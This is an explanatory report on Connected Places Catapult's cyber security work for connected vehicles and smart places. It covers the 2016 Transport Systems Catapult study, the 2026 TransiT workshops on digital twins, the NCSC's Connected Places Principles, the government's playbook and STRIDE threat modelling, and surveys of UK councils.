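# Connected Places Catapult's work on cyber security for connected vehicles and smart places

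## The Catapult and the security problem it works on

Connected Places Catapult ("the Catapult") is a British innovation body for transport, cities and construction. It helps small firms bring new technology to market, runs trials with transport operators and councils, and advises government. Some of its work, like some of a predecessor's, is on cyber security. This work covers how an attacker might interfere with connected vehicles, roads and towns, and what the people who run them can do about it.

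A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) exchanges data with its surroundings, drives itself for some or all of a journey, or does both. "Connected place" is the government's term for what most people call a smart city, an area whose services run on networked sensors and data. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) says on its policy page, *Secure connected places*, that it avoids the older term "smart city" because people disagree on what counts as "smart" and because rural communities also use the technology, for instance to monitor the environment or predict when a road will need repair.

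### What a Catapult is and who pays for it

The government funded the first Catapults in 2011 to help turn research into products that companies can sell. There are now nine, each with its own field, such as offshore renewable energy or cell and gene therapy. Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, set them up and oversees them, but each is a private, not-for-profit organisation.

DSIT's guidance for other departments, *Working with Catapults* (2023), describes three sources of income for Catapults. DSIT funds a core grant, distributed by Innovate UK, to pay for expertise, equipment and demonstrations that the market does not supply. Catapults also compete with businesses and research bodies for collaborative research grants, and sell services to companies and the public sector. The core grant for all nine Catapults is £1.6 billion for the five years to March 2028, up from £1.2 billion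 in the previous five, according to DSIT's *2023 Update to the ‘Catapult Network Review’* (2023). Innovate UK's parent body, UKRI (2026), still counts Catapults among the 58 centres, institutes and units that receive its core funding.

Innovate UK normally limits research organisations, including Catapults, to 30% of the eligible costs of a collaborative grant project, though DSIT notes that a particular competition can allow up to 50%. Companies therefore hold most of the budget in a typical consortium, and if a trial with a security component carries the Catapult's name, someone else quite possibly built that component.

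DSIT puts the Catapult among the "service or systems focused" Catapults, which work with companies and public bodies to create new markets. In evidence to the House of Lords, a witness described the systems Catapults as "more like consultancies". Unlike centres that exist mainly to share expensive machinery, the Catapult mostly brings people and contacts to a project, along with access to places such as Bristol Temple Meads station, where small firms can try out products among real passengers.

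### The merger of 2019

The Transport Systems Catapult, in Milton Keynes, and the Future Cities Catapult, in London, had both been operating since 2013. In November 2018 the trade publication TransportXtra reported, in *Transport and Cities Catapults to merge*, that the two would form a single body with more than 200 staff, under an agreement that also secured a new five-year funding deal from the government. Connected Places Catapult began operating on 1 April 2019. At its launch, it said it had inherited work with over 715 small and medium-sized firms, 234 technology demonstrators and more than 150 reports.

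Connected Places Catapult (2026) later described the merger of the two centres as "government-mandated". The launch announcement justified it in terms of markets and growth, with a "whole system approach" to movement in and between places, and did not mention security. The merger still affected security work, because a car that exchanges data with a traffic signal had spanned the remits of two organisations and, after April 2019, fell within the remit of one.

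### Present size and priorities

The most useful source on the Catapult's finances is Endole's *Connected Places Catapult*, a profile from a company-data service. It shows that in the year to March 2024, turnover rose 10% to £51.6 million and the number of employees rose 6% to 308.

The Catapult's annual reviews instead report what happened to the firms it helped. *8,468 jobs and £698m investment linked to innovation support* (August 2026) summarises the latest review, which counted 336 UK businesses supported and 67 demonstrations and trials in 2025/26. The £698 million is private investment raised since 2019 by the firms with the most intensive support, not income for the Catapult. A year earlier the figures were 550 small and medium-sized firms and 94 demonstrations and trials. The two counts of firms may use different definitions, but a drop would fit the Catapult's March 2026 announcement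 that it would concentrate on individual businesses with high potential to grow in transport and construction.

Cyber security is not among its stated priorities. In *Driving innovation for connected places* (2025), its impact report for 2024-25, the Catapult set out three for the following year:

- transport decarbonisation, including hydrogen, zero-emission ships and freight;
- urban innovation, including testbeds for public spaces and digital planning;
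- data infrastructure, including a hub for sharing data between sectors and tools to help infrastructure operators prepare for extreme weather.

The August 2026 summary does not mention cyber security either, and on its home page Connected Places Catapult describes its field as transport, construction and data infrastructure. The 2025 report has a page on connected and autonomous vehicles, where the Catapult says it contributed to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but the issues it names there are liability, insurance and responsibility. The Catapult seems to treat security as part of other projects and not to advertise it at present.

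Digital Catapult, a separate centre from Connected Places Catapult, also works in this field, and the similar names make it easy to credit one centre with the other's work. Digital Catapult published *Securing connected transport systems through cyber-aware Digital Twin infrastructure* (2026), a case study of the firm ANGOKA. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real system, kept up to date with live data.

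### Why connected vehicles and places are hard to secure

Traffic lights, flood barriers and self-driving cars are cyber-physical systems, in which computers measure or control something physical. The attack surface of such a system is all the points where an attacker could try to enter or disturb it. In a connected place the attack surface is large, and it is often unclear who is responsible for which part.

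Much of the security problem comes from divided ownership. DSIT lists local authorities, universities and transport operators among the organisations that buy and run the technology, and the suppliers range from sensor makers to data analytics firms. A council may own a set of traffic signals while a contractor maintains them, a mobile network carries their data and a software company analyses it on rented servers. The passing buses and cars belong to others. Each party can secure its own part reasonably well and still leave a gap where two parts meet. For example, a supplier's remote maintenance login is a way into the system that the council may have forgotten or never known about.

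The age of roadside equipment is another problem. It stays in service for decades because replacing it means closing junctions and digging up roads. SCOOT, which Zenzic's *UK CAM Sector Timeline* describes as "a leading adaptive urban traffic control system", adjusts signal timings to the traffic that its detectors measure, and its origins go back to the 1970s. Engineers of that period could reasonably assume that anyone able to send the system a command was entitled to send it. That assumption no longer holds once an operator connects such equipment to a modern network, even if only so that staff can see it on a dashboard, because far more people can then try to reach it.

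The physical effects also rule out some ordinary remedies. An office can unplug a compromised computer and carry on with the others, but unplugging a traffic signal creates a new hazard. Even routine software updates need more caution than in an office, because a bad update can stop traffic just as an attack could.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability at one junction

Security engineers usually divide the problem into three properties. Confidentiality means only people and systems with permission can read the information. Integrity means the information is accurate and nobody has altered it, or the system that handles it, without permission. Availability means the system works when its users need it.

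At a crossroads on a bus route, for example, wire loops under the tarmac and a camera on a pole detect approaching traffic. A controller in a roadside cabinet uses their readings to set how long each approach gets a green light, and it exchanges data with the council's control room. A radio unit receives messages from passing vehicles with their position and speed, accepts priority requests from late buses, and broadcasts the time of the next signal change so that an automated car can slow down smoothly.

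Confidentiality at this junction mostly concerns the people in the vehicles. One position message reveals very little, but several weeks of them, matched with number plates from the camera, could show when a particular household leaves home and returns. Designers can reduce the risk by having vehicles regularly change the identifier they transmit, although this makes it harder to trace a vehicle that is sending false messages.

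An attack on integrity could be as simple as posing as a late bus. If the signal controller accepts the request for priority, the main road gets extra green time and a queue builds up on the side road. An attack that turns the lights green in every direction is much less likely, because signal controllers normally have a separate safety check that stops conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green together. That check doesn't cover radio messages, so an attacker might broadcast a false message that the light is green while the lamp is red. A car that compares the message with its own camera should detect the mismatch, but a car that relies on the radio alone would not. Digital signatures help by letting a receiver confirm that a message came from an approved sender and that nobody changed it on the way. They don't prove that the message is true, since a bus with a faulty or hijacked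 computer can still sign a false position.

Someone might attack availability by jamming the radio, cutting the link to the control room or locking the control room's computers with ransomware. In all three cases, a well-designed junction falls back on its own sensors, or on fixed timings if the sensors fail too, so traffic slows but keeps moving. If the controller fails, the lamps go dark and drivers have to decide among themselves who goes first.

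Protecting one property can damage another. Signatures depend on digital certificates, which expire, and a junction whose certificates have lapsed may start rejecting messages from genuine buses. The safety check typically responds to a dangerous conflict by shutting the signals down. This is the right choice for the people crossing, but it also lets an attacker who can trigger the check turn off the lights. Priorities also differ from those of an office network. A council would want to keep travel records confidential, but integrity and availability matter more at the moment a car enters the junction.

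### Who does what in the UK

No single body is in charge of securing that junction. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the UK's technical authority on cyber security. It writes guidance, including the 2021 Connected Places Cyber Security Principles, but leaves system owners to apply it.

Ministers and their departments set policy. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) began the government's programme on secure connected places, and DSIT took it over in 2023. DSIT's team commissions research, publishes guidance for buyers and suppliers, and takes advice from an External Advisory Group led by Greg Clark, who chaired the Catapult until March 2026. The government may have reorganised its departments again since then. The University of Warwick's *Powering the next generation of electrified mobility* (2026), published in August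 2026, credits a vehicle programme to a "Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade", and it is unclear which department the connected places team now belongs to.

Vehicles have had a separate line of funding and policy. The government set up the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV) in 2015 as a joint unit of its transport and business departments. According to Zenzic, CCAV awarded a first £20 million to 21 research projects and feasibility studies in 2016. CCAV was best known for years for funding research, but it now sits within the Department for Transport and describes its task as putting the Automated Vehicles Act into effect. The UK Government's promotional booklet *Connected and Automated Vehicles* dates an early piece of vehicle security guidance, the "Key Principles of Cyber Security for CAV", to 2017.

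Government and industry created Zenzic in the same year to coordinate the country's testbeds, and they still fund it jointly. The testbeds are tracks, road networks and simulators equipped for testing vehicles and their communications. There were four testbed sites at the start and eight by 2025. Zenzic now shares a chair and a chief executive with the Advanced Propulsion Centre, a body that supports cleaner vehicle technology (Advanced Propulsion Centre UK, *APC Zenzic board appoints new Chair*, 2026).

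The risk stays with whoever runs the service, which for most local roads is a council. The council chooses the equipment, signs the contracts and answers to residents when the signals fail. It remains responsible for the junction even if it follows NCSC guidance fully and hires a good supplier.

Connected Places Catapult has only indirect influence: it can produce evidence, bring people together and argue for changes to the rules. It counted five standards and regulations that it had influenced in 2024-25. It has no power to inspect a council's systems, fine a supplier or order anyone to fix a fault, and taking part in one of its trials does not give a product any official mark of security. The government approves vehicles for the road. The bodies that hold the powers and the budgets decide whether to act on the Catapult's security advice.

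### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

- **2016:** The Transport Systems Catapult reports on cyber security for connected vehicles.
- **2017:** The government issues cyber security principles for connected and automated vehicles.
- **April 2019:** Connected Places Catapult begins operating.
- **May 2021:** The NCSC publishes its Connected Places Cyber Security Principles.
- **2023:** DSIT takes over the secure connected places programme from DCMS.
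- **April 2026:** Neil Sachdev succeeds Greg Clark as chair of the Catapult.

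## What experts told the Catapult in 2016 and in recent workshops

The Catapult's record on security starts with a November 2016 report from one of its predecessors, the Transport Systems Catapult. *Cyber Security and Intelligent Mobility*, by Thirunavukkarasu, Feltham, Bonne and colleagues, assesses how exposed transport would become to attack over the following ten years. "Intelligent mobility" was the fashionable term for transport that runs on shared data, from self-driving cars to apps that plan and sell a whole journey. Three of the eight core team members worked for the Transport Systems Catapult and two for IBM. The others came from Digital Catapult, Coventry University and the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body.

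### How the 2016 team gathered its evidence

The team read reports and academic papers, held interviews and ran a workshop. It gives the number of experts as 70 in the methodology but thanks 74 in the appendix, and it puts the number of publications at "over 70" in the text but over 100 in a graphic on the next page. The team asked about current practice, coming technologies, the most critical issue for the future and priorities for action. It then sorted the trends under political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings, ranked them, and traced the consequences of each on a diagram called a Futures Wheel.

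About 80% of the interviewees named autonomous vehicles as a major security issue for the next ten years, and more than 90% named the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with network connections. Every expert involved expected attacks to keep becoming more frequent and more severe.

These figures show which risks people in the field recognised in 2016. The appendix names a wide range of organisations, 54 in all, including GCHQ, Network Rail, Boeing and Jaguar Land Rover. But nobody in the study tested a system or counted incidents, and interviews can't establish how often attacks succeed or which defences work. Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues give the themes of their questions but not the wording, so readers can't tell whether people raised autonomous vehicles themselves or agreed to a prompt. Some participants' employers, such as NCC Group and IOActive, sell security services and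 gain when transport companies take the threat seriously. IBM, Digital Catapult and Coventry University supplied both authors and interviewees. The appendix lists the transport authorities for London and Greater Manchester but no council, although councils carry the risk on most local roads.

### Eight drivers of change

The authors thought intelligent mobility differed from older transport in three ways: automation, new services that combine several operators' data, and cities whose systems depend on each other. They expected the three to merge, and identified eight drivers behind the change:

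1. Travellers and companies come to expect an internet connection everywhere.
2. Security technology improves quickly, and criminals exploit the same advances.
3. Technology becomes a bigger part of travelling, for instance through contactless payment.
4. Road, rail, air and sea operators start to see cyber security as a shared problem, but still follow different standards.
5. Privacy remains in dispute.
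6. Attackers become more organised, mostly for money, and staff with weak passwords give them a way in.
7. Transport is critical national infrastructure, yet a complicated mix of public and private bodies runs it.
8. Safety and security turn into one problem.

The anonymous comments from interviewees are often sharper than the analysis around them. One objected that investment in smart cities was based on the assumption that attackers would strike directly, when they would increasingly come in through suppliers and other connected services. Another expected control systems to move to a few cloud platforms in the medium term, which would also concentrate the power of an attack. This is hard to reconcile with the executive summary's prediction that control will gradually spread among many providers.

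### Whether safety and security are one problem

Much of the argument depends on the eighth driver. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with wear, weather and human error, and security engineers with deliberate attacks. When software controls railway points or a lorry's brakes, any of these can cause the same crash. Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues therefore expected the two fields to become "one and the same".

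They are right about the consequences but less so about the methods. An engineer can estimate how often a part will fail and add a second one, because two independent parts rarely fail together. The second part gives less protection against an attacker, who can make both fail at once during rush hour. The two aims can also conflict with the service. The authors doubted that passengers would put up with a vehicle that kept stopping whenever it detected a possible breach.

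### Strategy and culture as the obstacle

The recurring theme in the interviews that most struck the authors was that technology was not necessarily the problem. Interviewees believed industry could deliver the products, but they saw no strategy covering all forms of transport and no working culture that treated security as seriously as safety.

Security firms told the Catapult they couldn't work out who in transport was responsible for what, or which standards a product had to meet. Transport companies often included security in a large tender or went to a big software vendor, which left little room for small firms. The paper also cites a survey by the security company Tripwire, in which 85% of business executives rated their board's understanding of cyber security as good or excellent, compared with 54% of IT professionals.

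The diagnosis is plausible because ownership of an ordinary road junction is divided, and better encryption won't determine which contractor should close an old login. However, companies that sell technology were likely to say it was ready.

Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues turned the diagnosis into three broad challenges:

- Lay the foundations, with better knowledge of the market, sound security habits and clear standards.
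- Organise the sector's defence, with shared governance, quicker exchange of threat intelligence and more innovation.
- Make security pay as business models change.

The last of these contains the report's best economic point, which is that the owners of roads and stations will have less money and less reason to invest in security if journey-planning apps take a growing share of the revenue while the owners keep the equipment that attackers can damage. The report also recommends that companies collect only the data they can use, because a large store of personal data attracts thieves.

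### The five steps and what came after

The report ends with five recommended steps. It names "primary actors" for each, such as industry, academia and government, but no deadline, budget or lead organisation. Later work matches several of the steps, but the report didn't necessarily cause it, and some of it was already under way in 2016.

1. Review whether established security principles still suit connected transport. The government issued principles for vehicles in 2017, and the NCSC published its Principles for connected places in 2021.
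2. Draw up technology and research roadmaps. The Catapult wrote one running to 2035 for a Department for Transport board, as Connected Places Catapult's *Transport Digital Twin Vision and Roadmap launched by Transport Minister* (2023) records. It is a roadmap for digital twins, not the security roadmap that the 2016 team wanted.
3. Train the workforce. The Catapult later ran workshops on the skills needed to protect transport tunnels, where an attack could affect ventilation, fire suppression or power, according to Digital Twin Hub's *Using digital twins for enhanced security in transport tunnels*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Transforming Transport* describes a "notable shortage" of people trained to use digital twins for security, and proposes a working group and new training. The shortage of 2016 had evidently not gone away.
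4. Share information about threats and vulnerabilities across all forms of transport. Progress here is hard to judge from outside, because such exchanges usually work in confidence.
5. Speed up innovation in transport security. Digital Catapult, which had a member on the 2016 team, now promotes the firm ANGOKA's work on securing connected transport.

### The forecasts, ten years on

Most of the report's big numbers came from market-research firms. Two were Gartner forecasts for 2020, of 20.8 billion connected things and 250 million connected vehicles on the road. The first was far too high, since the research firm IoT Analytics estimated the total at the end of 2020 at about 12 billion, not counting phones and computers. The vehicle forecast is harder to check because "connected" can describe anything from a car with an emergency-call unit to one that downloads its own software. Neither number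 matters much to the argument, because the danger depends on what the connected things control and how well their owners protect them.

The Transport Systems Catapult's own forecasts are weaker. Its timeline of about twenty security technologies shows cryptocurrencies in widespread use across the mobility sector by 2026, which hasn't happened. It also puts cryptography at the prototype stage in 2016, although the contactless cards that the report mentions elsewhere already relied on it.

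Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues make an error that could have misled a transport operator. They write that attackers compromise 99.9% of vulnerabilities within a year, so even adequate patching will not prevent exploitation. But in their source, Verizon's 2015 report on data breaches, 99.9% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited had been public for more than a year. Most victims had had plenty of time to install a fix, so the figure supports patching.

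### A podcast with a cryptographer

The Catapult has also drawn on security expertise from its own board. In the Catapult's podcast episode *Technology cycles and cyber-secure places with Dr. Alison Vincent*, its chair, Greg Clark, interviews Vincent, a non-executive director. She has a doctorate in cryptography and has held senior posts at Cisco, HSBC and IBM. The topics include 5G, the safety of national digital infrastructure, and the balance between privacy and new uses of data. Because both speakers sit on the Catapult's board, the episode is better evidence of the Catapult's outlook than of the threat.

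### Attacks on linked digital twins

In 2026 the Catapult again brought practitioners together to discuss security, this time for TransiT, a research hub led by Heriot-Watt University and the University of Glasgow. The hub has eight universities and almost 70 industry partners, and uses digital twins to look for low-cost, low-risk routes to zero-emission transport. The Catapult hosted four workshops for TransiT between June and October, but only the first was about security.

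Connected Places Catapult held its workshop *Cybersecurity in Transport Digital Twins* (2026) in London on 9 June. Guests spent the morning on threats and the afternoon on governance and regulation. The organisers' example was a low-carbon port, whose cranes, berths, ships and energy supply may belong to different organisations, each with its own digital twin.

The damage an attack can do depends on what the digital twin controls. *Twinning for Decarbonisation* (2025), a review by CENSIS, Scotland's innovation centre for sensing technology, defines a digital twin as having a two-way link, in which sensors feed the model and the model can send commands back to the real equipment. An attacker who gets into a twin with a live link back to the equipment may be able to move a crane, while an attack on a twin used only for planning can at worst mislead the planners.

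TransiT's *Transport cybersecurity in focus at industry digital twinning event* lists the scenarios that guests considered:

- In false data injection, an attacker feeds the twin fake readings. If the port's twin believes that a charging ship is drawing less power than it is, it might start more cranes than the supply can bear. A simple check will reject an absurd reading but not a plausible one, so the operator needs a second, independent measurement.
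- In a denial of service attack, critical data or systems become unavailable, for instance because the attacker floods a server with requests. The twin then stops or carries on with old data.
- Loss of view means that operators can no longer see the true state of the system on their normal screens. With loss of control, they can't act through those screens. A crane may be running perfectly well while nobody in the control room can tell, or stop it.
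- A data leak exposes information held in the twin, which could include a detailed plan of the port for use in a later attack.

Linking twins makes these problems worse. A false reading that enters the energy company's twin can reach the port's twin as a trusted input, and the port cannot inspect the original sensor. Connected Places Catapult's *Gemini Call* (2026), a half-hour online session on 7 July, covered such cascading failures between transport and energy.

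Chris Jones, the Catapult's director of data and digital products, told the June workshop that digital twins could enlarge the attack surface and expose critical national infrastructure. Dimitrios Pezaros of the University of Glasgow said in his summary that guests had discussed the difficulty of tracing an attack to its source and the lack of skills in digital twins, cyber security and industrial control. TransiT describes no incident that a guest had suffered and no test of a defence, so this, like the 2016 material, is evidence about what worries practitioners. The NCSC, which gave the keynote, had already published guidance on the secure design of digital twins. ENSIGN (2025), another research project, recommended that guidance to its followers in May 2025.

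TransiT's security researchers have published a study in the journal *Computers & Security*. According to TransiT's *Cybersecurity research on digital twins lacks ‘real-world’ organisational insight, study warns*, Stefanos Evripidou and colleagues searched more than 1,800 academic works and focused on 41 that dealt with people or organisations. They found that very little is known about how organisations secure digital twins in practice. Research on security in general suggests that staff are likely to tire of rules that slow their main job and find ways round them, and that managers are then likely to leave security out of decisions. The team proposes judging each twin's security needs by its purpose, its importance and how closely it connects to physical equipment. It also calls for interviews and long observation inside real projects, which would fill some of the gap that one-day workshops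 leave.

The third workshop, Connected Places Catapult's *Connectivity for net zero transport* (2026), brought around 40 industry guests to Glasgow on 17 September. It covered the mobile, satellite and other links that carry data between vehicles, roads and computers. According to TransiT's *Connectivity is key to transport decarbonisation, industry event hears*, TransiT researcher Mohammad Al-Quraan warned that if connectivity fails, everything that depends on it "inherits this fragility". The concern was reliability more than attack, but a broken mast and a jammer can both cut off the data a digital twin needs.

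The series closed in October with a discussion for fifteen invited guests, including the NCSC, at the House of Lords. In TransiT's *House of Lords roundtable explores digital twins, energy systems and the future*, Ali Nicholl of the Catapult says digital twins face a gap in deployment, "not a technology gap", and blames fragmented governance, inconsistent data standards and a lack of trust. Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues had heard much the same about security ten years earlier. The repetition suggests that the obstacle is real and persistent, although both accounts came through a Catapult, whose purpose is to get technology into use.

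## Guidance and surveys for connected places

The government's main advice to councils on this subject is a set of 14 principles ("the Principles"), which the NCSC published in May 2021. The Transport Systems Catapult's team had asked in 2016 for a review of security principles for connected transport. The NCSC's *Connected Places* is for the people in an authority who own the risk and for the engineers and security staff who run the systems. It has three groups of principles:

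- Understanding the connected place (1 to 5): its purpose and what depends on it, the risks, governance and skills, the role of suppliers, and the law.
- Designing it (6 to 10): the layout of the system, its exposure to attackers, the protection of data, resilience and growth, and monitoring.
- Managing it (11 to 14): powerful user accounts, the supply chain, upkeep and replacement, and the response to incidents.

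Most of the guidance consists of questions to ask and good habits to adopt, with very few measurable requirements. A council can therefore apply the same text to street lights, parking or social care, but neither the council nor anyone else can easily tell whether it has done enough.

### A council buys traffic signals

A council that wants signals that adjust to traffic detected by sensors should first decide which impacts it will not accept. The NCSC's example is a fault or attack that changes the lights and makes crashes more likely. The council might accept long queues for a morning but not unlit signals outside a hospital, and it can use this choice to decide where to spend its money.

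Next the council maps its dependencies in both directions. The traffic signals need power, a data link, working sensors and probably a supplier's software, while buses, ambulances and the neighbouring council's roads depend on the signals. The council should also check whether a foreign government could influence its suppliers, though few councils have anyone qualified to judge this. The NCSC warns that a government could put pressure on a supplier through its owners, directors, staff or investors, or through the country where the supplier stores data.

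The design should then limit exposure. Firewalls should block every connection except the ones the signals need, and engineers should remove default passwords and switch off unused services. Dividing the network into zones keeps an attacker who takes over a parking sensor away from the signal controllers. Monitoring should run separately from the signals, so that an intruder can't delete the evidence or see whether anyone has noticed the intrusion. Staff who can change signal timings should do so from a computer that they don't use for email or browsing.

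The NCSC also wants critical functions to keep a basic service when live data fail. Traffic signals could switch to fixed timings, for example, and the council should test this by disconnecting the data feed before it accepts the system. False data wouldn't trigger the fallback, so the NCSC's suggested duplicate sensors and checks for suspicious readings also matter.

Finally, the council plans its recovery. It needs to know who leads the response, whom to tell, how to restore clean software and who may switch the signals back to automatic control. The NCSC recommends that a council without its own response team hire a certified company.

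The NCSC's advice on outdated components suits roadside equipment less well than the rest of its guidance. It tells authorities to replace these components as soon as possible and to reduce the risk in the meantime. A council that has to dig up a junction to replace them could be managing that risk for ten years.

None of these steps moves accountability to the supplier, as the NCSC states under both governance and suppliers. A council can write minimum security requirements into the contract, along with a right to audit, a duty to report suspicious activity and a way to end the contract, but it then has to carry out the audits. If a contractor leaves a default password in place, the council may have a claim against the contractor but is still accountable for the traffic signals.

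### The Catapult's part in the Principles

The NCSC presents the Principles as its own work and names the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, then the government's adviser on physical and personnel security, as its partner. Its launch statement, *Cyber experts set out blueprint to secure smart cities of the future* (2021), quotes the NCSC's technical director and Matt Warman, the minister for digital infrastructure, but does not mention the Catapult. The Catapult also credits the NCSC in the notes to its podcast *Connected and secure places*, in which the Catapult's chair, Greg Clark, interviewed Warman. No published source shows that the Catapult drafted the Principles.

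The documented collaboration was with DCMS and began after publication. In *Enhancing growth and managing risks in secure connected places*, Warman and Clark announced that the Catapult would provide expertise to the department's policy team, both directly and through a new External Advisory Group chaired by Clark, and would help DCMS reach and support buyers. The article is a statement of intent and contains no example of advice the Catapult had given.

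A second article, *Progressing our work on Secure Connected Places*, appeared on Connected Places Catapult's website the following year, but "we" in it refers to the DCMS team. It covers the department's new collection of guidance, its analysis of suppliers and its plans for a survey, and attributes none of them to the Catapult. The Catapult's publicly visible contribution is therefore mostly publicity and providing a chairman. Any private advice it gave officials may have mattered more, but outsiders can't judge that.

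### The External Advisory Group

Under DSIT's *Terms of reference*, the Group's role is to advise on the secure connected places programme, explain the practical difficulties of deployment, comment on strategic and regional issues, help with outreach and find examples of good practice. It has no decision-making power. Members receive no pay or expenses, and the minutes don't attribute remarks to individuals.

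DSIT lists 26 members. Three have direct links to the Catapult: Clark; Paul Wilson, its chief business officer; and Alison Vincent, who chairs the Digital Twin Hub and sits on the Catapult's board. Six work for councils and five for universities. Another five come from companies, including Angoka's executive chairman and a member from the security firm NCC Group. The rest represent bodies such as the Welsh Government, the Local Government Association and the British Standards Institute.

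The minutes of two of the Group's meetings are public. According to DCMS's *Secure Connected Places External Advisory Group* minutes of October 2022, officials reported on their projects and a recent survey, and researchers from Royal Holloway presented a study of whether the market gives suppliers a reason to follow good security practice. Members asked for more progress on standards. In one of the few definite responses to a member's comment, DCMS promised to look for lessons in a Belfast project on involving residents in smart city trials. The minutes of the March meeting, DSIT's *Secure Connected Places External Advisory Group* (2023), cover a new guide for councils, the move from DCMS to DSIT and a visit to Japan and South Korea. Members again raised standards and offered to publicise the guide. On this evidence, the Group's role was to give feedback on work that officials had already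 started.

The rules on conflicts of interest matter because the Catapult also promotes firms that sell connected places technology. Warman and Clark say it is "advocating for innovative UK businesses operating in this growing market". Stricter security rules could raise costs for some of those firms and bring customers to others. DSIT asks members to consider themselves independent of central government, which is odd for a Catapult whose core grant came from DSIT, and has no similar requirement for independence from industry. Members must declare conflicts before they join and at every meeting. The chair then decides, after consulting officials, whether the member may take part. There is no separate procedure for the chair's own conflicts, and the chair makes the final decision on membership.

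Nobody declared a conflict of interest at either meeting. In October 2022 the Digital Twin Hub gave a presentation and invited members to join its community. The minutes record that the Catapult by then ran the Hub, but don't list this as a conflict. This was a small matter, and a group like this would be of little use without members who know the market. Still, the Catapult's people could easily have made a standing declaration.

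It is unclear whether the Group still meets. It was supposed to meet about every twelve weeks and publish its minutes. In March 2023 Clark expected the next meeting that June or July, but by January 2026 the government had published no later minutes. The terms name Clark as chair and give his post at the Catapult, which he has since left.

The ministry has also changed. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July 2026 that the government would divide DSIT's functions among other departments. The cyber security team moved to a new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, as the team's director explains in DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). The connected places programme, which an earlier department of the same name started, presumably moved with it.

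### The Playbook and STRIDE

Councils told officials that they needed practical material to go with the Principles. In response, DSIT published the UK government's *Secure connected places playbook* in May 2023 and revised it in March 2024. Plexal, Daintta and Configured Things wrote it under contract. The Catapult's only visible connection with the playbook is through the Advisory Group, which heard about the project while it was running and again when the first four resources were ready.

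Six local authorities took part after an open call. The team put them in three pairs: Westminster with Merthyr Tydfil, Perth and Kinross with Bradford, and the South London Partnership with Dorset. They tried out drafts in short rounds of testing and focus groups, then gave exit interviews. The resources include an introduction for colleagues to the Principles, a governance guide with template documents, and advice on procurement. The 2024 version added a guide to incident response.

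The most technical resource teaches STRIDE, a method that engineers at Microsoft developed for finding threats to a system. Staff draw the system and go through six kinds of threat for each part of it. For the council's new signals, they might write down:

- Spoofing: a laptop plugged in at the roadside passes itself off as a traffic sensor.
- Tampering: an intruder alters the stored timings so that one road hardly ever gets a green light.
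- Repudiation: somebody changes the timings and can deny it, because six engineers share one login.
- Information disclosure: images from the traffic cameras leak.
- Denial of service: a flood of messages cuts the control room off from the signals.
- Elevation of privilege: a contractor's account that should only show faults gains the power to change timings.

The method's main benefit is prompting people who aren't security specialists to ask about things they would otherwise miss, such as the shared login. It doesn't estimate how likely each threat is, and it won't reveal a weakness in a part they forgot to draw.

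Another limit of the Playbook is that its material generally assumes that the council controls its own technology policies, as DSIT's *Connected Places Cyber Security Principles 101*, one of its resources, warns. This particularly affects traffic signals. In London, where Westminster and the South London Partnership are, Transport for London runs the signals, so a borough could follow all of the guidance and still have little influence over the signals.

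The six authorities had volunteered, and the project tested whether they found the resources useful but didn't test whether their systems became harder to attack. DSIT planned to try the Playbook with 12 authorities in the next phase, which Plexal's *The Secure Connected Places Research Project* describes as a second round of the same research. DSIT offered those 12 authorities dedicated security support, which probably improved the feedback, but a council that reads the documents without that support shouldn't expect the same results.

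### What councils say they do

The best figures on use of the guidance come from Pye Tait Consulting's *Surveying UK Connected Places* (2022), a survey for DCMS. A minister wrote to the chief executive of every local authority, and the online questionnaire was open for five weeks in June and July. Pye Tait kept 188 valid responses, 173 from local authorities and 15 from other organisations such as universities and transport operators. Roughly 40% of the UK's local authorities replied, a good response rate for a voluntary survey.

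The security figures below come only from the 100 respondents who already managed connected places technology, of whom 89 were from local authorities. The 73 who hoped to start using it answered a separate set of questions about security.

| Among organisations managing the technology | Share |
|---|---|
| Knew of government guidance on connected places security | 88% |
| Had read the Principles | 71% |
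| Had procedures for responding to an incident | 71% |
| Had procedures for checking suppliers' security | 61% |
| Had visited the government's guidance collection | 39% |
| Knew of PAS 185, a specification for security-minded cities | 30% |

A 71% readership is high for a technical document just over a year old. The true figure may be lower, because people interested in security were more likely to answer and nobody checked the answers. The figure for incident procedures is also 71%, but this is a coincidence and doesn't show that one led to the other.

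The results on suppliers are worse. Although the NCSC insists that councils stay accountable, 39% had no procedure for checking a supplier's security but hoped to introduce one. About one in six organisations, 17 in all, said they had no minimum requirements for suppliers. This is calculated from Pye Tait Consulting's figure of 8.3%, which is a percentage of all the boxes ticked, and respondents could tick several unless they chose "none". One London authority had assurances from its suppliers about security testing but wondered, "Does the reality meet the contractual commitment?" Three respondents said that their organisation could complete a purchase without involving technical staff.

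Pye Tait also reports that 64% of respondents thought the division of security responsibilities with suppliers was clear and 46% did not. These figures add up to 110%, so they cannot be used as reported, but either one would mean that a large minority were unsure who was responsible for what.

Nevertheless, 80% of respondents felt quite or very confident that they could identify and manage the risks. Only 16% said they had comprehensive knowledge of the equipment in their connected place, so some of that confidence is hard to justify.

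DCMS also wanted to know about sellers. Its *Secure connected places market analysis* (2022), by the consultancy Frontier Economics, examines what stops the market from working well for buyers and sellers, with an emphasis on cyber security. It covers areas ranging from traffic management and connected vehicles to smart meters and assisted living. Five months after publication, officials told the Advisory Group that they still had questions about how the market was performing.

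### Universities, railways, airports and museums

Few organisations other than councils answered the survey, so DSIT paid for separate research on them. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Connected Places Research* draws on 50 hour-long interviews with people in higher education, rail, aviation, sport and culture. It can't provide percentages for those sectors, but it explains behaviour better than the survey.

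Few interviewees used the term "connected place". They talked about a "smart campus" or a "smart station", bought devices one at a time to save money or improve service, and had no overall strategy. Lack of skills, which also makes equipment difficult to keep secure, was the main obstacle to doing more, followed by lack of money. One small gallery had hired a supplier to install cameras that counted visitors, then struggled to use them when the employee who had arranged it left.

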